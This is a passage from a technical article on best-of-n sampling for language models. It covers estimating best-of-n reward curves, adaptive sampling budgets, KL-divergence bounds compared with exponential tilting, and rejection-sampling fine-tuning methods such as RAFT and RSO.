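provided that m is large enough relative to ln(1/δ). The square root is the error from estimating the tail with m samples. Quadrupling m halves it, while raising N from 100 to 10,000 increases it by only 41%. The other term covers the case in which none of the N samples lands in the fitted region, and is negligible at N = 100. The constant c depends on the reward distribution, so the bound gives no error in reward points for a particular prompt. It also assumes that the tail is exactly normal above the cutoff.

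The experiments test the predictor indirectly, through a search method built on it. The search writes several 100-token openings for a solution, samples m completions of each, and predicts the best reward each opening could reach. It then uses the remaining samples on the opening with the highest prediction. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, with 1,000 samples per problem, the highest rewards added up to 120.2 for the search and 92.9 for ordinary best-of-n with the small Llama model. With Qwen2.5-7B the totals were 256.0 and 247.1. Choosing the opening by its average reward instead of its predicted maximum lowered the total from 91.2 to 61.5 at 500 samples, so the tail of the reward distribution seems to hold useful information that the mean lacks.

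The experiments don't establish that the predictions are accurate. The search used between 20 and 65 completions per opening, so each fit used about two to seven scores. That was apparently enough to rank the openings, but it is too few to estimate a maximum accurately. The totals are also reward-model scores, not counts of solved problems. The paper also claims that the search matched best-of-1,000 with half the samples, but the totals for that comparison, about 338, don't agree with its other figures for the same model and benchmark.

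### Estimating the curve from one pool of responses

Developers who can draw a larger sample can measure the curve instead of extrapolating it. Nakano and colleagues described an efficient way to do this in an appendix to WebGPT. They draw one pool of N responses, with N at least as large as any n of interest, and average the winner's value over every possible batch of n responses from the pool. Drawing n new responses many times for each n and recording the winner's value each time is simpler but wasteful, because every repetition uses n responses to produce a single number.

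There is no need to list the batches. Sort the pool from the lowest selection score to the highest and call the responses S₁ to S_N. Response Sᵢ wins a batch exactly when the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 responses below it. The estimate is therefore

Σ v(Sᵢ) · C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n), summed from i = n to N,

where v is the value to be averaged and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Each batch consists of n independent draws from the base policy, so its winner has the right expected value, and averaging over overlapping batches leaves that expectation unchanged.

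Suppose the pool is Lambert's four scores from earlier, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. It contains six possible batches of two. The top response scores highest in three of them, the second in two and the third in one, so the best-of-2 estimate is (3 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.5 + 0.3)/6 = 0.567. The same pool gives 0.425 for n = 1, 0.65 for n = 3 and 0.70 for n = 4. The earlier table gave 0.531 for best-of-2 because it assumed that the model could write only these four responses and could repeat one. Here the four are a sample from a much larger set, and allowing repeats would bias the estimate downward.

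The value v can come from a different model than the score used for selection. Suppose a second model gives the four responses, in the same order, values of 0.3, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4. The estimated value then rises from 0.375 at n = 1 to 0.45 at n = 3 and drops to 0.40 at n = 4, even though the selection score rises throughout. In WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues selected answers with one reward model and valued them with another, trained on separate data. This method predicted human preferences well up to 64 samples, but they expected it to overestimate the value at much larger n, where selection would also favor answers that the second model overrates.

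An unbiased estimate can still be noisy. The top response in a pool of N has a weight of n/N, so when N = 100 and n = 50 it gets half the weight in the estimate. A smooth curve can also be misleading, because all its points are estimated from the same pool and their errors tend to be in the same direction.

The method needs a value for every response that could win, and these are hard to collect when the value is a human rating or a customer's reaction. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) describes an estimator that needs only one observed outcome per prompt. It uses the same counting over batches, but averages a predicted value for each winner. It then corrects that average with the weighted prediction error on the one response whose outcome is known. The weight is the probability that best-of-n returns that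 response, divided by the probability that the base policy does. If ties are negligible, this equals n·Fⁿ⁻¹, where F is the response's percentile as a fraction, so it can be computed from the pool without the language model's probabilities. At n = 8, a response at the 90th percentile has a weight of 3.8, and a median response has a weight of 0.06.

Schweisthal and colleagues tested the estimator on grade-school math with three small language models and two reward models, using 512 stored responses per problem. At n = 256, a method that only reweights the observed outcomes gave confidence intervals 1.7 to 5.5 times as wide as theirs. This advantage depends on decent predictions. In a synthetic test with deliberately poor predictions, their interval at n = 256 was the wider of the two, although it contained the true value more often. Every method is short of useful observations when n is large.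 At n = 256, a response at the 90th percentile has practically zero weight, so only the few prompts whose observed response ranks near the top contribute to the correction.

### Spending samples where they help

Best-of-n sampling requires n generations and n scorings for every prompt, and the developer fixes n in advance, as *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) notes. If rewards are normally distributed, the second sample adds 0.56 standard deviations to the expected reward and the 101st adds less than 0.004, though both require the same computation. Waiting time rises more slowly than computation because a system can generate responses in parallel until it runs out of memory. In *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) could fit 120 responses at a time on one H100 GPU, so best-of-480 took either four GPUs or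 four times as long. They give 4 to 128 as the practical range for n.

Prompts differ in how much they gain from extra samples. A question the model nearly always answers correctly gains almost nothing, and once the model has produced a correct answer, more samples are useless. *AdaBoN* (2025) gives an example with two prompts, rewards of 0 or 1, and an average of 25 samples per prompt. Splitting the samples evenly gives an expected total reward of 1.72 out of 2, while drawing some for each prompt first and dividing the rest according to the results raises it to 1.87.

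Dividing samples unevenly between prompts helps less when rewards are close to normal. The best split then gives each prompt samples roughly in proportion to the standard deviation of its rewards. With 100 samples and two prompts whose standard deviations are 1 and 3, a split of 25 and 75 yields a combined gain of 9.17 points, compared with 9.00 for an even split. An even split would need about 112 samples to match that gain.

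AdaBoN shares a budget among many prompts, which suits work that isn't urgent, such as making training data. For a single user's question, the system can instead draw one response at a time and stop at the first one that scores above percentile t. This takes 1/(1 − t) draws on average, and the accepted response has an expected percentile of (1 + t)/2. Matching the expected percentile of best-of-40 takes 20.5 draws on average, 49% fewer. But the user has to wait while responses are drawn in sequence, and the system doesn't know which score corresponds to percentile t.

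Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, a November paper, limit the process to two batches. If the best response so far is at percentile u, then N more samples raise the expected percentile by

N/(N + 1) − u + u^(N+1)/(N + 1).

If the best response so far scores higher than a fraction u of the model's responses, 20 more samples raise that fraction by an expected 5.8 percentage points when u is 0.90, but by only 0.35 when u is 0.98. The system draws another batch if the expected improvement is worth more than the predicted computation and waiting time. A slow first batch is a sign that the server is busy, so the system is then less likely to draw another.

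Jacobson and colleagues ran simulations with stored rewards from 24 combinations of language model, reward model and prompt set. With no penalty for waiting, the method matched best-of-40 with 10.1% less compute. Knowing the true percentiles would have raised the saving to 25.0%, so estimating them from the first batch lost most of the possible saving. With a high penalty for waiting, highly variable delays and delays proportional to batch size, the method reduced the combined total of compute and waiting penalty by 28.2%. The reduction was close to zero when delay didn't depend on batch size. All the delays came from a statistical model, and these figures assume that the first batch's speed predicts the second's as well as possible, so savings on a real server could be smaller. The method also values a percentile point equally on every prompt, although a point corresponds to more reward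 on prompts where rewards vary widely.

Sun and colleagues' speculative rejection saves computation within each batch by abandoning weak drafts early. It starts far more responses than the GPU has memory to finish, sometimes thousands. When memory is nearly full, the reward model scores the unfinished drafts, and the system drops a fixed fraction of them, starting with the lowest-scoring. The main tests dropped half. The system repeats this each time memory fills up, then returns the highest-scoring response among those it completed. This works only if early scores predict final ones. In an example with 1,000 responses, scores after 256 tokens clearly correlated with final scores, and an ideal cutoff would have saved 85.5% of the tokens while keeping the response with the highest final score. The ideal cutoff can be determined only after the responses are finished, so the real method sometimes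 drops the best draft.

With Llama-3-8B and one of the reward models, speculative rejection on a single GPU reached a reward that ordinary best-of-n needed 16 to 32 GPUs to reach. The reduction in GPUs was smaller for Llama-3-8B-Instruct because its shorter responses leave fewer chances to reject drafts. The researchers also had GPT-4-Turbo compare the responses each method selected with those from best-of-120. Averaged over three models, speculative rejection won 66% of the comparisons and best-of-3,840 won 63%, though for Mistral-7B best-of-3,840 won more often, 76% to 69%.

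In these comparisons, the last five doublings of n, from 120 to 3,840, helped much less according to a different judge than according to the score used for selection. A best-of-3,840 response should outscore an independent best-of-120 response 97% of the time, since each of the 3,960 samples is equally likely to have the highest score. GPT-4-Turbo preferred the best-of-3,840 response 63% of the time on average, and only 53% of the time for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

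## How far does selection move the policy from its starting point?

A larger n uses more computation and also moves the best-of-n policy further from the base policy. Researchers usually measure this distance by KL divergence and plot expected reward against it, so they can compare quite different methods on one chart. By this standard, the better method gets more reward at the same divergence. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treat the divergence as a resource that an optimization method uses up.

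### A formula that depends only on n

Suppose that no two responses to a prompt have the same score and that each response has a very low probability, so that the scores are practically continuous. Best-of-n sampling then multiplies the probability of a response at percentile u by n·uⁿ⁻¹. The factor n is there because the response can be any of the n draws, and uⁿ⁻¹ is the probability that the other n − 1 draws all score lower.

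The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the selected responses:

KL(πₙ ‖ π₀) = ln n + (n − 1) · E[ln u]

The selected response's percentile is below u with probability uⁿ, so −ln u exceeds t with probability e^(−nt). That is an exponential distribution with mean 1/n. Substituting E[ln u] = −1/n gives

KL(πₙ ‖ π₀) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula doesn't depend on the reward distribution, so a developer can calculate the divergence without any reward scores. The table compares the formula with the exact divergence when there are only two possible responses, a case that violates the formula's assumptions.

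| n | Formula (nats) | Exact value for two equally likely responses (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.69 |

By the formula, each doubling of n adds about 0.69 nats when n is large. Gao and colleagues used up to 60,000 samples, which corresponds to only about 10 nats.

### Why the formula is only an upper bound

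Stiennon and colleagues, and many researchers after them, treated the formula as exact. In 2024 Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound, and the two-response case is their example. One response scores 0 and the other scores 1. Best-of-n sampling returns the worse one only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. The divergence is then

ln 2 − h(2⁻ⁿ), where h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

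As n grows, h(2⁻ⁿ) shrinks to zero and the divergence approaches ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The divergence can't exceed ln 2 because even a policy that always gives the better response only doubles that response's probability.

The divergence also has a limit when a checker marks answers as right or wrong, even if the model can word a right answer in millions of ways. If the base policy is right with probability p, the divergence never exceeds ln(1/p), which is 1.20 nats when p is 30%.

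The formula is accurate when the n draws are unlikely to include the same response twice. Beirami and colleagues show that if no response has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With δ at one in a million and 100 samples, the error is at most 0.02 nats. Long responses are usually very unlikely to repeat. If a model gives every token of a 200-token response a probability of 80%, the whole response has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. Short factual answers can repeat much more often, and in tests with Google's Gemma 9B, the formula was already far too high at about 20 samples for the question "What is the capital of France?"

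The win rate against the base policy is less sensitive to repeats than the divergence is. It is at most n/(n + 1), as explained earlier, and falls short of that by at most (n − 1)δ/2. This bound grows linearly with n, whereas the bound on the divergence error grows with n². In the two-response example, the win rate levels off at 75%.

For prompts where repeats matter, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator based on ε, the probability that the base policy gives to the selected response:

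(1 − ε)ⁿ · [ln n + (n − 1) ln(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + (1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ) · ln[(1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ)/ε]

When nε is tiny, the estimate is almost the same as the formula. When nε is large, it is close to ln(1/ε), the divergence of a policy that always gives the selected response. For two equally likely responses and n = 4, the estimate is 0.50 nats, while the exact value is 0.46 and the formula gives 0.64. The estimate for a prompt is the average over several runs. The researchers conjecture that the expected value of this average is never below the exact divergence. They have no proof, but the conjecture held in tens of thousands of randomly generated cases.

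The estimator needs the base policy's probabilities, so it can't be used through an interface that returns only text. It can also be noisy. In one example, the top-scored response has a probability of one in 10,000 and four others share the remaining probability equally. The true divergence levels off near ln 4, or 1.39 nats, until n approaches 10,000, when the rare response begins to appear and the divergence climbs again. In that range, estimates vary widely between runs.

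For most published results, the correction favors best-of-n sampling. A chart that uses the formula plots the method at too high a divergence, so the real trade-off between reward and divergence is at least as good as the one shown.

### The most reward a given divergence allows

How much could any method gain at the same divergence? The answer involves exponential tilting, which reweights the base policy by exp(r/β). Call the tilted policy π_β. The KL divergence of any policy π from π_β cannot be negative, and writing it out gives

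E_π[r] ≤ β · KL(π ‖ π₀) + β · ln E₀[exp(r/β)],

where E₀ is the average over the base policy's responses. The two sides are equal only if π is π_β itself. For a fixed β, the right-hand side depends on π only through its divergence from the base policy. So no other policy with a divergence as low as that of π_β can match its expected reward. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove this uniqueness in a slightly different way.

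If the rewards are normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the last term equals μ + σ²/(2β). The gain over the base policy is then at most β·KL + σ²/(2β). This holds for every β, and the tightest limit comes from setting β = σ/√(2·KL):

gain ≤ σ√(2·KL)

Tilting reaches this ceiling exactly. It shifts a normal reward distribution upward by σ²/β without changing its width, and the divergence is σ²/(2β²). A gain of one standard deviation therefore requires a divergence of at least half a nat, and a gain of three requires at least 4.5 nats.

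The table compares the ceiling with the gain from best-of-n sampling, using the expected maximum of n normal draws from the previous section.

| n | KL (nats) | Best-of-n gain | Ceiling | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56σ | 0.62σ | 91% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03σ | 1.13σ | 91% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54σ | 1.67σ | 92% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51σ | 2.69σ | 93% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24σ | 3.44σ | 94% |

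Tilting could achieve the same average gain as best-of-100 while moving the policy 3.14 nats instead of 3.62. Faria and Smith show that, under strong assumptions, best-of-n sampling approximates tilting with β near σ/√(2 ln n), or 0.42σ at n = 100 with their correction for finite n. The approximation gets the average reward about right but not the spread. The scores of best-of-100 responses have a standard deviation of only 0.43σ, while tilting leaves it at σ. A tilted policy with the same average gain of 2.51σ would still score less than one standard deviation above the base policy's mean about 7% of the time, which practically never happens with best-of-100. Best-of-100 therefore moves the policy about half a nat further but gives more consistent scores, a benefit the average reward doesn't measure.

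Mroueh (2024) proves in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that the same ceiling holds for any reward distribution whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with parameter σ. No method can exceed this ceiling, however good its training algorithm. With somewhat heavier tails, the ceiling rises to σ√(2·KL) + c·KL, where c depends on how heavy they are, so a base policy that occasionally writes outstanding responses has more room to improve at the same divergence.

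If all rewards lie between 0 and R, a different argument shows that the gain is at most R√(KL/2). *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses this bound. It requires no assumption about the tails, but it is of little use for large n because it exceeds R, the largest possible gain, once the KL passes 2 nats, at about 20 samples.

Gao and colleagues' experiments roughly agree with the square-root law. Reward-model scores eventually grew about in proportion to √KL for both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, but a straight line fitted the best-of-n scores poorly. Normally distributed rewards would make the curve bend only slightly, with the ratio of gain to √KL rising from 1.28σ at n = 2 to 1.33σ at n = 1,000. The scores were therefore probably not normally distributed throughout.

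### Is best-of-n sampling close to optimal?

Best-of-n sampling comes close to the highest win rate against the base policy that any policy can achieve at the same divergence. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) derive the optimal policy in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*. Win rate is the expected percentile of the response, so the optimal policy maximizes expected percentile instead of expected reward. It reweights the base policy by exp(c·u), where u is the response's percentile and c sets the strength. At the divergence of best-of-2 sampling, their equations give an optimal win rate of 67.6%, compared with 66.7% for best-of-2. At the divergence of best-of-10, the two are 90.95% and 90.91%. Gui and colleagues conclude that best-of-n sampling is essentially what reinforcement learning from human feedback would produce if it used a suitably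 transformed reward.

Their result assumes continuous scores and a judge that ranks responses exactly as the reward model does. Other ways of selecting can do worse by this measure. Beirami and colleagues show that the earlier method of drawing one response at a time and stopping at the first in the top fraction w has a divergence of ln(1/w). It matches the win rate of best-of-10 with about half the draws, but its divergence is 1.70 nats instead of 1.40. The better method depends on whether it matters more to save computation or to limit divergence.

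How close best-of-n comes to the largest possible gain in expected reward at the same divergence depends on the reward distribution. Best-of-100 achieves 93% of that gain when rewards are normally distributed. When they are exponentially distributed, it achieves only 76%, gaining 4.19 standard deviations where tilting could gain 5.49.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with a larger shortfall. A model has three possible responses, with probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5% and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 raises the expected reward from 0.086 to 0.239, but tilting with the same divergence would raise it to 0.318. Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so it shifts a lot of probability from the worst response to the middle one, which is hardly better. Tilting favors the top response more strongly because its reward is so much higher.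 In this example, best-of-n sampling needs about 50 samples to come close to the optimum. The paper proposes choosing among the n responses at random with a preference for high scores, which can get close with fewer samples.

Yang and colleagues prove a more general result, but under strong assumptions. In their model, each token is an independent draw from the same distribution, and the reward of a response is the sum of the rewards of its tokens. They let the number of samples n grow exponentially with the response length m, as n = exp(mδ). As m increases, the divergence per token between the best-of-n policy and the tilted policy goes to zero.

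In real language models, each token depends on the earlier ones. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extends the proof to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of preceding tokens, with rewards that are sums of scores for short stretches of text. This removes the least realistic assumption about the language model, but a reward model's score for a whole answer is rarely a sum of local scores.

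The exponential number of samples is harder to avoid. At a tenth of a nat per token, a 200-token response would take e²⁰, or about 485 million, samples. The theorem also concerns divergence per token, so the total divergence between the two policies can still grow with length. These results explain why best-of-n sampling and tilting have something in common, but a developer can't use them to determine how close the two are at n = 16.

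Yang and colleagues also tested finite n numerically. With randomly generated distributions over more than 1,000 outcomes, the best-of-n policy was always within 0.01 nats of the tilted policy for n up to 1,000. The difference is much larger with normal rewards. One of their lemmas implies that if a policy has the same divergence as a tilted policy but a reward lower by s, it is at most s/β nats from that tilted policy. For best-of-100 with normal rewards, the distance equals this limit, which is 0.49 nats.

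A result from Balasundaram and Rameshwar may explain the discrepancy. Best-of-n sampling multiplies probabilities by a factor proportional to exp((n − 1) ln F), and tilting multiplies them by one proportional to exp(r/β). The two policies coincide exactly when ln F is a linear function of the reward, so that rewards have a hard ceiling and become exponentially rarer below it. The logarithm of a uniform random number has exactly this distribution. Yang and colleagues used the logarithm of a random probability as the reward in their tests, so their rewards may have had nearly the same distribution. In contrast, the upper tails that Li and colleagues measured for a real reward model looked normal.

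Mroueh offers a bound for finite n when the rewards lie between −M and M. The divergence between the best-of-n policy and the tilted policy with a budget of ln n nats is at most

√(2π) · (M/β) · (e^(2M/β) − 1) / √n.

The bound is divided by √n, but a larger n also requires a smaller β, which raises the bound. For rewards spread evenly over the range, 2M/β is about 272 at n = 100, so the bound is far too large to be a useful guarantee.

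All these comparisons fix the divergence for each prompt. Mroueh instead limits the average divergence over prompts, which makes best-of-n sampling look worse. When responses are long, best-of-n with a fixed n uses about the same divergence on every prompt, while tilting with a single β uses more on prompts where rewards vary widely. For example, if two prompts have normally distributed rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 3, best-of-100 gains an average of 5.0 points per prompt. Tilting with the same average divergence of 3.62 nats gains 6.0, using 0.7 nats on the first prompt and 6.5 on the second. Best-of-100 therefore reaches 83% of the ceiling under the average limit, compared with 93% when the divergence is fixed for each prompt. Drawing more samples on the second prompt would recover part of the difference.

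### What KL divergence fails to measure

Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can move a long way without gaining any reward. Suppose a policy starts every response with a greeting that the base policy uses once in a million responses, and then continues as the base policy would. Its divergence from the base policy is ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats, which is more than the divergence of best-of-1,000,000 sampling. If the greeting affects neither the reward model's score nor the rest of the response, the gain is zero.

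A targeted change can also alter behavior substantially at a low divergence. Suppose the base policy gives dangerous instructions in one response out of 10,000. Raising this to one in 100, while keeping the relative probabilities of all other responses unchanged, adds only 0.036 nats, less than a fifth of the divergence from best-of-2 sampling. KL divergence is an average over responses, so a large change in the probability of a rare response barely affects it. Averaging over prompts likewise hides changes that occur on only a few prompts.

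Best-of-n sampling can make any kind of response at most n times as likely, because the selected response can be of that kind only if at least one of the n draws is. If the original policy gives a dangerous response one time in 10,000, best-of-10 will give one at most one time in 1,000, however highly the reward model scores such responses. Exponential tilting has no such fixed limit, since a high enough reward can bring even a rare response's probability close to 1.

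The divergence also depends on the direction of the comparison. Mroueh calculates that the divergence of the base policy from the best-of-n policy is n − 1 − ln n for continuous scores. At n = 100 this is 94.4 nats, compared with 3.62 in the usual direction. The usual direction puts little weight on responses the policy has stopped giving. Removing the lower-scoring half of the base policy's responses produces a divergence of only 0.69 nats. Losing those responses is fine if they were bad, but not if the reward model has misjudged a useful style of answer.

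KL divergence also doesn't measure how much the meaning of responses changes. A policy may be many nats from the base policy if its responses only word the same content differently, and very close to it if a few important sentences gain a "not". Developers who want to preserve particular qualities can measure them directly. Gui and colleagues did this for response length on a set of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that best-of-8 sampling achieved a high win rate while changing the average length very little.

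Two methods can produce the same KL divergence from the starting policy without optimizing equally hard. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning had a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling at similar scores, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare how hard different methods have optimized.

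## How is the gain from selection trained into the model?

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning moves the repeated sampling from answering time to training. If training worked perfectly, one response from the new model would be as good as the best of n from the old one. With 10,000 training prompts and n = 32, developers generate 320,000 responses in advance and then 31 fewer for each question the model answers. After about 10,300 questions, they have saved as many responses as they generated in advance, not counting the compute used in the training run itself.

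### One round of fine-tuning

Lambert, in *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of the textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, divides a round into four steps:

1. Choose the training prompts and a reward model.
2. Draw n responses to each prompt from the current model.
3. Score all the responses and select some of them.
4. Fine-tune the model on the selected responses, with the same loss as in ordinary instruction tuning.

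For each token of a selected response, the loss is the negative log of the probability the model gives that token. The sum over all tokens is −log π(y|x), so training makes the whole response more likely. The reward model's scores only determine which responses enter the training set and don't appear in the loss.

Developers have published little about the details, and Lambert notes that no standard implementation exists. Reusing the prompts from earlier supervised training is the simplest option but can lead to overfitting. For the selection step there are two obvious rules, which keep either the top response to each prompt or the top responses overall. They give different results on Lambert's example of five prompts with four responses each:

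| Prompt | Scores | Kept by the per-prompt rule | Kept by the overall rule (top five) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.6 | none |
| Average | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The overall rule gives a slightly higher average, but it drops prompt 5 and uses prompt 3 twice. If low scores mean that a prompt is hard, the rule leaves out the prompts the model most needs to be trained on. Some developers also keep only one response per prompt, which here would leave four examples.

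A more basic problem with the overall rule is that it compares scores across prompts. Only score differences between responses to the same prompt have a clear meaning, so adding 0.35 to every score for prompt 5 would not change what the scores mean. But the overall rule would then keep two responses to prompt 5 and none to prompt 1, while the per-prompt rule would keep the same five responses.

Lambert's accompanying code, which runs the procedure on grade-school math, pairs each selection rule with a control that trains on randomly chosen responses. If training on the selected responses does no better than the control, the reward model isn't providing useful information on those prompts. In theory, training on random samples drawn at a temperature of 1 should not change the model, because the model already gives those samples the right probabilities. In practice it may, for example through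 overfitting, and samples drawn at a lower temperature train the model to behave as if its temperature were lower.

### Why training on the winners works

Averaged over many winners, the loss splits into two parts:

−Eₙ[log π(y|x)] = H(πₙ) + KL(πₙ ‖ π)

Here Eₙ is the average over responses from the best-of-n policy πₙ, and H(πₙ) is that policy's entropy, which training can't change. The KL divergence is zero only when π equals πₙ, so ordinary supervised training on the winners leads to the best-of-n policy, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

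The same loss can be written as an average over all of the base policy's responses, not just the winners. Best-of-n sampling multiplies the probability of a response by n·Fⁿ⁻¹, where F is the response's percentile as a fraction, so

−Eₙ[log π(y|x)] = −E₀[n·Fⁿ⁻¹ · log π(y|x)].

Training on the winners thus amounts to training on everything the base policy writes, with each response weighted by n·Fⁿ⁻¹. With n = 8, a response at the 99th percentile has a weight of 7.5, and responses below about the 74th percentile have weights below 1. Selection applies these weights automatically, so nobody has to calculate F. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) shows that when draws can repeat, a number between 1 and n replaces the factor n.

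A single response from a perfect copy of the best-of-8 policy would beat one from the base policy 89% of the time, as judged by the reward model. Real copies win less often, for several reasons.

The first problem is limited data. Developers often have just one winner per prompt, and the policy with the lowest possible loss on such a dataset would repeat that winner every time. Developers hope the model will instead learn what winners have in common. Gui and colleagues tried plain fine-tuning on winners and saw only a marginal improvement over the starting model. They call the method data-inefficient because it discards all the losing responses. In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) found that the same method moved the model too far from the base policy for the reward it gained.

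A model may also be unable to represent the best-of-n policy, since judging a finished answer can be easier than writing a good one token by token. In *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn*, Seamus, Raman and colleagues mathematically compare fine-tuning on good responses with learning a reward model for best-of-n, on a toy task of generating bit strings. If the class of models contains one that fits the target exactly, fine-tuning does better because longer responses slow its convergence less. If no model fits exactly, the better approach depends on how the fit fails.

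Prompts outside the training set are a third difficulty. Best-of-n sampling scores actual responses to the user's question, while a fine-tuned model has to generalize from the questions it was trained on. Amini and colleagues trained summarization models on posts from two Reddit relationship forums and tested them on posts from other Reddit forums. Most of the fine-tuned models did about equally well on both, which is encouraging, although summarizing a different kind of Reddit post is a mild test of generalization.

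### RAFT

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) described an early general form of the procedure in *RAFT*, short for "reward ranked fine-tuning". In each iteration, they sampled n responses to each of 2,048 prompts, kept the top-scored response to each prompt, and fine-tuned the model on the kept responses for two passes. They then repeated the process with the updated model until the reward leveled off.

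The main settings are the number of prompts, n and the temperature. Developers can also add a KL penalty by ranking responses by

r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)],

where π is the current model and π₀ the starting one. A response that has already become much more likely then needs a higher score to win. In the tests, stronger penalties kept the model closer to its starting point but lowered the final reward, from 2.14 without a penalty to 2.03 with the strongest.

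Dong and colleagues started with a LLaMA-7B model already fine-tuned on the human-preferred responses in Anthropic's dialogue data. RAFT with n = 32 raised its average reward on held-out prompts from 0.77 to 2.29, compared with 2.08 for a reinforcement-learning baseline. The human-preferred responses averaged 1.87, so the model's responses ended up with a higher average reward than the kind of examples it was first fine-tuned on.

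A larger n helped moderately. At a temperature of 0.85, the final reward was 2.18 with n = 8, 2.25 with n = 16 and 2.33 with n = 32. Training time grew more slowly than n, partly because the larger batches needed fewer iterations. In a separate comparison at a temperature of 1, the run with n = 8 took 5 hours and the one with n = 32 took about 7. Human raters compared the resulting models on 100 prompts and preferred the n = 32 model on 40 and the n = 8 model on 24, with 36 ties. This suggests that the larger n produced a better model, but the sample is small.

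How much of the gain from selection did RAFT train into the model? The paper reports the average best-of-n reward of the starting model, which allows a rough comparison:

| n | Sampling temperature | Starting model, best of n | Trained model, one response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.7 | 3.41 | 2.20 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 2.91 | 2.18 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 2.48 | 2.14 |
| 32 | 1.0 | 3.43 | 2.29 |

Even after all its iterations, no trained model matched the reward that one round of selection achieved with the untrained model. The comparison is rough because the first reward column uses each run's own sampling temperature, while the trained models were all tested with the same settings. Some of the shortfall comes from testing on new prompts. At a temperature of 0.7, the reward was much lower on test prompts than on training prompts.

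The table also shows that temperature had little effect on the final reward, even though the best-of-8 reward fell by almost a point as the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.0. The highest temperature produced the most varied responses. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend sampling at the highest temperature at which the model still writes sensibly, with a larger n to make up for the lower scores.

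The winners can also come from a different model. The smaller GPT-Neo-2.7B started with an average reward of −1.23. Training on its own winners raised this to 0.21, and training on LLaMA-7B's winners raised it to 0.74. Meta similarly trained the smaller Llama 2 models on winners from the largest one. The smaller model then benefits from the larger model's better responses as well as from selection, so its gain can exceed any that best-of-n sampling from its own responses would give.

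### Aiming at the tilted distribution

RAFT trains on whichever response scores highest, even if its score is only slightly higher than the others or is the highest because of an error in the reward model. RSO, the algorithm from *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, instead uses the random acceptance rule described earlier, so the responses it keeps follow the exponentially tilted policy. It draws 64 responses per prompt and accepts eight. With β = 0, it would keep the eight highest-scoring responses. Of the four values tested, from 0 to 5, β = 0.5 gave the highest win rate according to the reward model.

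RSO also trains differently. It groups the eight responses into pairs, has the reward model pick the better one in each, and applies direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on pairs without reinforcement learning. The DPO loss for a chosen response y₁ and a rejected response y₂ is

−log σ(γ · log[π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)] − γ · log[π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x)]).

This is the reward model's training loss from the first section, with γ·log(π/π₀) in place of the score. The loss falls as the model makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one.

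The experiments used a 770-million-parameter model on Reddit summaries. The table gives win rates against the reference summaries according to three judges. The first is the reward model that also labeled the training data.

| Training method | Same reward model | Separate "gold" reward model | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on the top response (one round of RAFT) | 74.8% | 68.5% | 53.8% |
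| DPO on pairs from the starting policy | 88.6% | 78.1% | 69.0% |
| DPO on pairs from the tilted policy (RSO) | 92.4% | 82.2% | 71.9% |

RSO beat one round of RAFT by 18 points according to the language-model judge. Training on pairs accounted for 15 of those points, and the tilted target for the other 3. On dialogue, the win rate was 25.0% for one round of RAFT, 39.6% with training on pairs, and 41.0% for RSO, which adds the tilted target. RAFT might have done better with more rounds.

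Human raters saw a clearer benefit from the tilted target. Shown three summaries of the same post, they chose the RSO model's summary 48% of the time, the one from a model trained directly on existing human preference data 21% of the time, and the one from the model trained on the starting policy's pairs 10% of the time. Without the acceptance step, using more samples made little difference. The win rate with the language-model judge was 68.8% using all 64 responses, about the same as using eight.

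### Learning the best-of-n policy more directly

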